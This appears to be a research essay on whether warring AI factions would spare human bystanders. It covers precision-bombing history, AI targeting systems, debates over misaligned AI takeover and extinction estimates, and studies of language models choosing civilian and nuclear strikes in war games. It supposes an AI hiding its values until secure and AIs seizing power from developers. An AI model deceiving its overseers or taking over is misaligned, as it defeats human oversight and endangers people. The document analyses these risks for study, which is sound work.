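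Downes puts noncombatant deaths from war in the twentieth century at between 43 and 54 million. The historian Hew Strachan, in *Victims of War* (2008), calls this "a statement without precision", pointing out that historians know the military deaths of the First World War to the nearest million, but not the civilian deaths. He also questions Downes's use of "civilian" and "noncombatant" interchangeably, since an army doctor is a noncombatant but not a civilian. These are fair criticisms of the total, but they weaken a finding about when governments decide to target civilians less, because it does not require an exact count of the dead.

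Desperation may also be only part of the explanation. In *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, Chae calls military strength "a double-edged sword". Weak armies have less control over their soldiers, who grow desperate and kill less selectively. But a strong army does not protect civilians when the government has a strategic or ideological reason to harm them. Likewise, a faction with a hundredfold advantage could easily spare people but would still kill them if it had a reason to.

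Most of the governments Downes studied attacked civilians because the enemy cared about them or needed their work. Two indifferent AI factions would neither care about bystanders nor need their work, so starving one side's bystanders would not pressure it to surrender. An AI faction would also have no soldiers' lives to save by attacking bystanders, though it might attack them to save machines it could not quickly replace. In these respects, the desperation Downes describes would be less dangerous to bystanders than it was to civilians, unless one of the factions valued human life.

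His second motive applies more directly. An AI faction might want farmland for solar panels and expect the residents to sabotage the panels. It would have much the same reasons to remove the residents as a state that annexes a province, and it could have those reasons from the first day of the war, even if it was winning.

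## Whether precision weapons have reduced civilian deaths

A faction fighting an equal could lose the war if it held back its industry for a month, but aiming better might not put it at any disadvantage. A weapon that destroys a factory but not the nearby streets needs less explosive and kills fewer people. With accurate enough weapons, two AI combatants might fight over an inhabited planet and kill few of its people, even if neither cared about them. The United States and its allies have used guided bombs, which steer themselves to a target by laser or satellite signals, in every large air campaign since 1991. Those campaigns give some idea of how much better accuracy reduces civilian deaths in practice.

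### What better aim saves

Weapon designers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of all bombs land. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern and each bomb destroys whatever lies within *R* metres, a 90% chance of destroying a small target takes about

3.3 × (CEP ÷ *R*)² bombs

In *Disappearing the Dead*, a study of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Conetta (2004) puts *R* at about 20 metres for a 500-pound bomb. With a CEP of 100 metres, the attacker needs 83 bombs, and nearly all of them will hit something else. With a CEP of 10 metres, roughly what satellite-guided bombs achieved in tests at the time, one bomb is enough. Making bombs ten times more accurate therefore cuts the explosive needed to about a hundredth.

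But an air force that can destroy 83 targets with the bombs it once needed for one has a reason to look for more targets. It can also attack a command post in a crowded district that it would not have tried to hit with bombs that missed by 100 metres. Deaths per strike could then rise because the strikes are closer to where people live.

Even when a 2,000-pound bomb hits its target, it destroys or kills almost everything within 35 metres and has an 83% chance of incapacitating unprotected troops within 100 metres. Conetta argues that guided bombing works partly because a large blast makes up for a small miss.

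Better aim does nothing about a mistaken target. Suppose that a strike on a correctly identified target kills *a* civilians on average, a strike on a misidentified one kills *b*, and a share *q* of strikes are mistakes. The average number of civilians killed per strike is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

If, hypothetically, strikes on correctly identified targets kill an average of 0.1 civilians, mistaken strikes kill an average of 20, and 1% of strikes are mistakes, the overall average is about 0.3 civilian deaths per strike. Perfect aim might eliminate the deaths from correctly targeted strikes, but the mistaken ones would still keep the overall average at 0.2. In February 1991, for example, two American laser-guided bombs hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners had taken for a command post, and killed more than 400 civilians.

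### Deaths per thousand weapons

Over four American-led campaigns, the number of civilians killed per weapon rose as the share of guided weapons grew, so accuracy was probably not the main influence on civilian deaths.

| Campaign | Bombs and missiles | Share guided | Civilians killed | Deaths per thousand weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 227,000 | 8% | At most 2,500–3,000, according to the monitoring group Middle East Watch | 11–13 |
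| Kosovo, 1999 | 23,000–28,000 | About a third | 488–527, according to Human Rights Watch | 17–23 |
| Afghanistan, October–December 2001 | About 17,500 | 57% | 1,100–1,300, according to Conetta | 63–74 |
| Iraq, March–April 2003 | 29,199 | 68% | 3,200–4,300, according to Conetta, including those killed in ground fighting | No more than 110–147 |

This doesn't mean that guidance made bombs deadlier to civilians, because the attacker's aims and the location of the fighting affected the death toll more than the accuracy of the weapons did. Most of the bombs in 1991 fell on Iraqi troops in the desert, whereas in 2003 the coalition was advancing on a capital city to overthrow a government. Conetta thinks that fewer than 4,000 of the weapons used in 2003 fell inside large towns, but much of the other fighting took place in areas as densely populated as Pennsylvania.

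The Kosovo campaign, in which NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, supports this interpretation. Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which civilians died, and its researchers visited 42 of the sites. Near the end, NATO bombed more heavily and used a smaller share of guided weapons, yet the number of deadly incidents per strike stayed roughly constant. Much of the extra bombing was in a part of Kosovo whose residents had already left. Belgrade, where NATO used only guided weapons, had as many deadly incidents as any other city.

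The counts conflict widely even for this well-studied war. American officials acknowledged 20 to 30 incidents, a third or less of the number Human Rights Watch confirmed. Yugoslav estimates ranged from 1,200 to 5,000 deaths, although the Yugoslav foreign ministry's detailed but incomplete record listed only about 400, according to Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000).

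Some of the most useful protection for civilians in Kosovo came from restrictions imposed after civilians had been killed, rather than from accurate weapons. After a daytime attack on a bridge at Varvarin killed civilians, commanders told pilots not to bomb bridges in daylight, at weekends, or on market days and holidays. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the bridge had to be hit at midday. NATO could have destroyed it just as well at night, so a delay of only a few hours would have spared the people crossing it. The White House also quietly stopped American use of cluster bombs, which scatter hundreds of small explosives over a wide area, days after some killed civilians in the city of Niš.

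### Urban battles

The American-led coalition fighting Islamic State, an armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used guided weapons in cities. In March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb on two snipers on a roof in Mosul. The bomb hit its target, the building collapsed, and at least 105 civilians died. American investigators blamed the collapse on explosives that Islamic State had stored inside. The Associated Press later estimated that the battle for Mosul had killed 9,000 to 11,000 civilians, and attributed about a third of the deaths to bombing and shelling by the coalition and Iraqi forces.

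In Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, the American-led coalition used air strikes and artillery to support a local ground force. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) concludes that the coalition probably killed at least 1,600 civilians there in 2017. Investigators had gathered the names of 1,000 victims and verified 641 of the deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022). The coalition fired around 20,000 bombs, missiles and shells into the city, so 1,600 deaths would be about 80 for every thousand munitions fired.

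The Pentagon asked RAND, a research institute that often works for the American military, to find out what had gone wrong. RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* found that the military had followed its own rules, which went further than the law required, and that the main causes of civilian deaths were conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, as Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports. According to Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*, RAND also blamed the decision to encircle the city and the choice to keep American troops safer by fighting mainly from the air, which put civilians in greater danger.

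NATO had made a similar choice in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's *US and NATO Bombing and Civilian Deaths* describes how NATO used air power to make up for having few soldiers on the ground. Herold (2008), in *The Matrix of Death*, calculated that a ton of bombs killed about ten times as many civilians there as in Serbia in 1999, and that over 80% of the deaths came from close air support, strikes that help troops already fighting. His count appeared on an advocacy group's website, and others have reached lower totals. His emphasis on close air support is still plausible, because a pilot answering an urgent call has little time to find out who is in a house.

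Official figures probably miss many of these mistakes. In 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of more than a hundred coalition air strikes in northern Iraq for the *New York Times* and found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Khan later obtained over 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential casualty assessments. At the sites the *Times* visited for that investigation, misidentified targets accounted for 17% of the incidents but nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In the formula above, too, a small share of mistakes can cause a large share of the deaths.

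The bombing of Gaza has been far deadlier per weapon. By mid-December 2023, Israel had dropped about 29,000 air-launched weapons, and American intelligence agencies judged that 40 to 45% of them were unguided. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had by then counted over 18,000 people killed by war violence of all kinds. Even if only half were civilians, that is more than 300 civilian deaths per thousand weapons. Most of the weapons were guided, but they fell on one of the most crowded places on Earth, often on homes.

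Accurate weapons can also help an attacker who wants to kill civilians, as the war in Ukraine shows. The pilot of a small explosive drone watches the target through a camera until impact. The United Nations reported that such drones had killed nearly 400 civilians in Ukraine by April 2025. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately hunted civilians with drones in and around the city of Kherson, and called the killings crimes against humanity.

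### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

Air-power advocates read this history differently. Meilinger (2015), in *Sanctuary from Above*, calls air power probably the most discriminate weapon there is. Armed Forces Journal's *Lowering risk* credits guided weapons with substantially reducing civilian casualties, though it adds that they are only as good as the intelligence behind them. Some evidence from Afghanistan supports the advocates. From January 2009, air strikes accounted for only 6% of the casualties the NATO-led force caused among women and children there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Shows Air Strike Casualties Comparatively Low*. NATO commanders tightened the rules for air strikes that year, so the weapons may not be the only reason for the low share.

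These advocates are almost certainly right about attacks on the same target in the same place. For people living next to an arms depot, one guided bomb is less dangerous than 83 unguided ones. But the advocates cannot show that the attacker would have bombed the same targets without guided bombs.

Conetta considers the number of wars, and thinks accurate weapons made war look like a low-risk option. He estimates that American military operations killed about 50,000 people, including soldiers, from the 1991 Gulf War to early 2004, compared with about 2,000 in the previous 14 years. But these figures cannot show that accuracy caused the increase, because the Soviet Union's collapse also left the United States freer to intervene, and most of the bombs used in 1991 were unguided.

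Afghanistan after 2016 offers a cleaner comparison, since the aircraft and bombs stayed much the same. In 2017, the American military relaxed its rules for air strikes. *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (Crawford, 2020) found that the number of civilians killed by US-led air strikes rose by 330%, to 4.3 times its earlier level, between the last year of the Obama administration and 2019. The US Air Force released 1,337 weapons there in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, about 5.6 times as many, so the number of civilians killed per weapon fell by roughly a fifth.

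### Target lists made with AI

Until recently, the work of finding and checking targets limited how many an air force could strike. AI is removing this limit. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military relied on the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then suggests targets and weapons. It also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

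American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Within a month, American and Israeli forces had together hit 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), a Palantir executive claims that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, while one person planned twice as many for the Iran war in two weeks. That would cut the labour per target more than a thousandfold. He was promoting his company's product, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figure.

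On the first day, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The missile seems to have hit the exact coordinates its operators gave it, which sources told CNN came from old intelligence that did not show the school.

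Accounts of AI's part in this differ. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* mentions reports that service members used AI to help select the school and bypassed warnings about faulty targeting. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former officials say that human analysts put the base on a target list compiled over decades and missed the changes in satellite photographs. They think AI might well have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. The Pentagon has not published its findings. If the former officials are right, analysts failed to use available information, and a faster system working from the same list would have made the same mistake sooner.

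Maven recognises objects with roughly 60% accuracy, according to Military Times, while human analysts managed about 84% in tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Newer software may do better, but the director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because the enemy camouflages them.

Early evidence from Somalia comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. It found that civilian harm increased when American forces introduced AI to their targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The fighting itself may also have changed, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

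The most detailed claims about error rates and casualty limits concern Gaza. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each one. By their account, commanders allowed a strike on a low-ranking militant to kill 15 to 20 civilians, and one on a senior commander to kill more than 100. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

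If the officers' account is accurate, better software could have corrected the 3,700 errors but done little to protect the families of the other 33,300, because commanders had decided in advance how many relatives and neighbours they would accept killing in each strike.

A limit on expected civilian deaths may restrain very little. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Conetta cites a *New York Times* report that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all. If every prediction had been right, those strikes alone would have killed over 1,500 civilians.

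### The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme

In 2022, after years of deadly mistakes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to Tom Bowman in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), its staff studied who went in and out of a building before a strike. They might find that a suspected headquarters was a school, or recommend a smaller bomb. Some acted as a "red team", whose job was to argue against proposed strikes.

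Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, thought such work got in the way of fighting. He gave senior commanders three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut and two asked for no cut, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would lead to more misidentified targets and make its attacks less efficient.

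Hegseth overruled them. The programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. Other staff also vet targets, often long beforehand, but if that one person had reviewed all 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war without sleeping, each would have received 86 seconds. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the programme's main research centre fell from 40 staff to nine, who could not investigate the Minab strike. The centre scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official claimed Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection".

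In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people and places they could attack. In the spring of 2025, an American air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, by the Pentagon's count. The military said it had hit about 1,000 targets, but two strikes caused most of the deaths. Nobody can say how many of these people, or of the children in Minab, a full staff would have saved.

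In April 2026, a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. Hegseth had not approved the plan by the end of August. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that, since the cuts, the United States also did not attend a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it helped to found.

The full programme cost about $80 million a year, roughly 0.01% of American military spending. Most of the commanders who used it thought it made their forces more effective, and if they were right, its net cost was even lower. A cabinet secretary still dismantled it, before the Iran war began and when no equal enemy was threatening the country. Redwood Research's argument that a faint motive would be enough to keep humans alive has to account for cases like this, where protection costs almost nothing and the person in charge still doesn't want it.

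### When accuracy would protect bystanders

AI combatants could avoid some of the causes of these deaths. In Raqqa, the coalition protected its soldiers by bombing from a distance. A machine army would have no soldiers to protect, so it could send a cheap robot into a building to see who was there before attacking. Many of its targets would be automated factories with no workers inside. If those factories stood away from towns, accurate weapons might destroy them without killing anyone.

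To spare bystanders, a faction would have to get better at identifying targets as well as hitting them, while its enemy worked just as hard to deceive it. A capable opponent could build decoys and hide weapons among ordinary buildings. Checking a target also takes time, during which a mobile launcher can fire or move. If passing up doubtful targets reduced a faction's fighting strength by 1%, its chance of winning a war between equals might fall by half a percentage point. A faction that cared about people might accept this, but an indifferent one would check only as carefully as it needed to avoid wasting weapons.

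Deaths per strike would also have to fall faster than the number of strikes grew. If a faction's arsenal doubled every year and it used everything it built, it would carry out 32 times as many strikes after five years. Each strike would have to kill 97% fewer bystanders just to keep the yearly total from rising. American weapons in Afghanistan became about a fifth less deadly to civilians while their use grew more than fivefold. To do better, a faction would need a firm limit on the total bystanders it was willing to kill, because a limit on deaths per strike doesn't limit the number of strikes.

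Two indifferent factions would have no such limit. They might still use small, accurate weapons to save explosive, and many bystanders could survive as a result. That protection would last only while accuracy was the way to win with the fewest resources. A faction that wanted to deny its enemy a whole region would have no use for accuracy, and accurate weapons would not help people who had lost their farmland to solar panels.

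## What could make an AI faction value human bystanders

Accurate weapons protect bystanders only if whoever aims them has some reason to want bystanders alive. An AI faction might have one because its training left it with some concern for people, because another power paid or pressed it to spare them, or because it thought people were worth keeping for study or later trade. A very weak reason might be enough in peacetime, but it might have to be millions of times stronger in a war between equals whose industries double every year, because a faction that held back for a month would lose about 3% of what it was fighting for.

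### Concern left over from training

Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. People give some weight to what weaker creatures want, and he thinks humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on whatever weak creatures existed. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on people.

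He also expects an AI's preferences to be a jumble, as people's are, which gives concern for people many chances to arise. Suppose that a mind has *n* separate strands of motive, each with a chance *q* of including such concern. The chance that at least one strand includes it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a mind has a thousand strands, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one cares is about 63%. If the mind gave all its strands equal weight, a single caring strand would make up a thousandth of its motives. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the strands are independent. If one feature of training shaped them all, the chance that any of them cares would be no higher than the chance for a single strand.

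Yudkowsky, as Christiano understands him, thinks human kindness came from accidents of evolution that no machine shares. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano concludes instead that if so many separate accidents made humans kinder, other minds probably have their own accidents that do the same. Developers train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as anything on Yudkowsky's list.

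But human writing also records plenty of cruelty. A participant in a later discussion of the dispute pointed out that people's kindness often doesn't extend beyond their own group. An AI that learned to care from people might care mainly about its own side, as people often do in wartime.

Soares is more worried about what an AI would care about than how much. He accepts that people would have a decent chance of a good future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks few of the many ways to care about weak creatures would leave them alive and well. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes and let all but the most careful wishers ruin themselves. He doubts that even humans would do much better. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of helping it get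 what it wanted.

If Soares is right, making an AI care slightly is almost as hard as alignment, because the difficult part is giving it the right thing to care about. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes likewise argued that many parts of alignment would have to go very right for an AI to care about humans in a way that it would not distort once it became superintelligent. An AI that turned out so well, the commenter added, would probably not have seized power. The commenter thought an AI with some leftover interest in humans would nearly always satisfy it with crude simulated people who praised its work around the clock.

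Christiano thinks this greatly overstates how hard ordinary decency is. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else, without needing a theory of its deepest wishes. On survival, he seems to have the better argument. Few human wishes are as clear as the wish not to die, and a faction could largely respect it by keeping its factories and weapons away from people. During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would warp people instead of killing them, though he was talking about a chance of at least one in a thousand, not a likely outcome.

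The commenter's argument is also weaker for a war than for a takeover. An AI combatant might still be serving the government that built it, whereas an AI that has seized power from its developers is by definition not doing what they intended. If that government wanted to protect bystanders and its alignment work had succeeded, the faction could care about them a great deal.

### What competition does to a weak preference

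Christiano points out that a tiny amount of kindness hinders an AI so little that training would hardly select against it. But he accepts that if developers trained an AI for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability, it would stop being kind.

Training for war could teach an AI to disregard bystanders. If a developer puts an AI through millions of simulated campaigns and rewards it only for winning, then whenever sparing people lowers its chance of victory by, say, three percentage points, the AI gets slightly more reward on average by ignoring them, and it learns to do so. The developer could subtract points for dead bystanders, but the penalty would have to outweigh the reward lost by sparing them. A developer who feared losing a real war might not want to set it that high.

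Competition between AIs might have the same effect without any developer's involvement. Another participant in the later discussion expected AIs to build successors, and those best at seizing resources to multiply. Tiny concerns would be especially likely to disappear. But differences in growth alone would remove them very slowly. Suppose half of a faction's AIs spend 1% of their output on people, which slows their growth by 1%, while the other half spend nothing. After the others have doubled 35 times, the caring half will still make up 44% of the total. AIs that spent only a billionth of their output on people would grow almost as fast as the others. Selection threatens concern for people much more when holding back for a single month can decide which AIs survive.

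A patient AI could protect its values by hiding them. It could behave just like an indifferent rival until it was secure, and only then act on what it cared about. It would still care about people after the war, but they might have died during the fighting because it had done nothing to spare them.

### Greenblatt's estimates and Levin's reply

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that misaligned AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 30% chance that they would have a large one. Both estimates assume that the AIs have already taken effectively all power, so they don't cover a war between equals.

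He puts the chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction at 15%. The takeover itself adds about 5%, and an active wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them adds 4%, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half.

War would remove much of the protection behind these figures. A faction that held back alone would need a motive worth about 3% of the prize at one doubling a year, or 30% at one doubling a month. Greenblatt's large motives start at a thousandth of the prize, but he does not say how much larger they might be. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to the whole prize, about half would exceed 3% and a sixth would exceed 30%. His 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough would then be replaced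 by a 15% chance of an adequate motive in the slower race and a 5% chance in the faster one. The even spread is a guess, but any plausible alternative would also produce a large drop.

The commenter on his notes was more pessimistic, even about peacetime, and gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. As an example of caring, the commenter described an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it uses. Eight billion lives are then worth eight million stars. A month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, so this AI would delay its expansion by at most about 14 minutes to spare everyone. The commenter thought it would slow down to spare people, but it would not if that took longer than 14 minutes.

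In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argued that humans would fight back, so an AI takeover would probably end with either few deaths or almost total extinction. He also thinks protections tend to work until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can prevent a massacre until it collapses. He compares the outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of humanity, and expects about 89% of people to die if it takes over.

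The gap between Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% is probably smaller than it looks, because Levin seems to count as takeovers only the cases in which more than 1% of people die, whereas Greenblatt also includes takeovers that kill almost nobody. Levin gives 29% to extinction or near-extinction and 8% to the in-between cases. If about half of humanity dies in the in-between cases, the average share killed across both groups is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%, which matches his figure.

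Levin has a single superintelligence in mind. A war between two AI powers might be more likely than he expects to kill some people and spare others, because people in one faction's territory could survive while those in the other's starved. Bystanders who did not resist would also give neither side the reason for extermination that Levin fears most, which is human resistance. His point about sudden collapse still applies, however. A city can manage for a while without one power station, but if its water, food deliveries and hospitals all fail, most of its residents will die or leave, whatever the combatants intended.

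### Payment and pressure from other powers

A faction indifferent to humans might spare them if someone offered it enough in return. The offer would most likely come from a human-aligned enemy, which could be surprisingly generous.

With equal sides, an exponent of 2 and one doubling a year, a month's restraint leaves the indifferent faction with a 47.1% chance of victory and its enemy with 52.9%. The human-aligned enemy could promise to leave it a share *s* of the prize if the human-aligned side won. The indifferent faction breaks even when

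0.529 × *s* = 0.029

so *s* is about 5.5%. The human-aligned faction then has a 52.9% chance of winning 94.5% of the prize, which is worth the same as the 50% chance of winning all of it that it had before. It has saved people from its enemy's industry and lost nothing. This works because one side has to win, so whatever restraint takes from one faction it gives to the other. At one doubling a month, the promised share would have to be 37.5%, but the payer would still break even. Even a slight concern for people could justify such an offer.

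The two factions would have trouble trusting each other. The indifferent faction would have to believe that a victorious enemy would hand over a twentieth of everything to a rival that could no longer punish it for breaking its word. The enemy would need proof that the indifferent faction had really held back. Handing over resources during the war would avoid the first problem, but a faction that gave its opponent 1% of its own strength would lower its chance of victory by one percentage point, twice as much as if it had destroyed the same resources. It would also reveal how much it valued human lives, which the opponent could exploit with threats.

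A third power that cared about people and was as strong as each of the combatants could instead threaten to join the war against whichever side killed bystanders. That side would then face an alliance twice its strength, and its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20%. That 30-point drop is about ten times what it would lose by holding back for a month at one doubling a year, so the threat should deter the combatants if they believed it. But the third power would have to be willing to fight for people who could do nothing for it in return.

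### Aliens and simulators

Greenblatt also considers a much more speculative incentive, which is that an AI spreading through space might meet aliens who cared about humans and would reward it for keeping humans alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doubts that anyone could count on aliens to pay for humans in particular when they might want so many other things. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes estimated a 5–10% chance that aliens would give an AI a reason to keep humans.

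Some researchers think that whoever rewards an AI for sparing humans need never meet it. In what they call acausal trade, two parties that cannot communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. A civilisation that had built safe AI might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had seized power, and reward the ones that spared their creators. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare its own creators. Matolcsi defends a version of this argument, and Christiano thinks humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive in this way. Soares has said that a related argument for cooperation between distant civilisations looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

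The argument does not extend easily to war. A reward of a billionth of the prize is 29 million times too small to make up for a month's restraint at one doubling a year. If aliens rewarded only the winner, they would have to offer about 6% of the prize, which is more than a billion galaxies. For a power at peace, a quarter of a galaxy would be enough. Christiano imagined simulating AIs that thought they had won an easy victory, because such AIs need only a small reward to be merciful. An AI in an even fight therefore has less reason to suspect that it is in such a simulation.

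### People kept for study

An AI might value humans as objects of scientific interest, or as a guide to how other evolved species think. This motive could be more reliable in wartime than weak kindness, because a faction could satisfy it by sparing very few people.

Sheltering 10,000 people at 10 kilowatts each would take 100 megawatts, or one part in 200,000 of humanity's present energy use. If a faction had an industry of that size, giving up this share of its strength would lower its chance of victory by about one part in 400,000. Even a mildly curious faction might accept that. But this would save only one person in 800,000, and curiosity would give the faction no reason to protect the rest. It might also decide that it could learn all it wanted from brain scans, frozen cells and the contents of libraries.

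### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers cannot yet test an AI that runs its own mines and armies, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between these countries, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Later researchers have looked more closely at whom the models will kill and what changes their decisions.

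*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about civilians. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each war, copies of one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Five actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and another five were strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.

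| Model | Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | Strikes on civilian targets per game | Strikes on dual-use targets per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

All three models therefore broke the rule of distinction in some games. However, the six countries chose up to 252 actions in each game, and random choices would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than a tenth as many. The models behaved as if they had a strong aversion to attacking civilians but no firm rule against it, and the aversion was much weaker for targets with some military use.

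It also seemed to fade as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a typical death toll based on real attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He warns that these tolls are rough and useful only for comparing models. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. He also had no human players for comparison.

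*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what happens when restraint means defeat. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under pressure. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in about one game in six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. It still tried to limit the killing. In one game, it planned several small nuclear strikes on military targets and explicitly avoided population centres. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch its missiles at its opponent's cities and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear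 war deliberately.

This roughly fits the argument that an AI is more likely to spare bystanders when doing so barely hurts its chances of winning. GPT-5.2 gave up its reluctance to use nuclear weapons when that reluctance would have lost it the game, but it kept its reluctance to hit cities, which probably did little to reduce the military effect of its strikes. Its careful targeting might not have saved many people, though, because Payne had programmed random accidents into the game, and one of them turned the limited strikes into all-out nuclear war.

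He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. He could not check this without access to its training. He also could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. The game also assigned each leader a personality, one of them "unpredictable", so some of the aggression may have been role-play.

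A much larger test suggests that models' restraint is inconsistent as well as conditional. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in 151 invented situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but making nuclear threats in 8–22%. Three models became significantly more likely to choose nuclear threats or use when added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

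The researchers asked every question five times. In the crises, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Bystanders need a faction to show restraint every time, so even rare lapses would matter if it had to make many such decisions. Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its answers. An AI commander with that chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 100 independent decisions would have an 85% chance of using them at least once. Real decisions would not be independent, however, and Gemini's recommendations may have come mostly from a few extreme scenarios.

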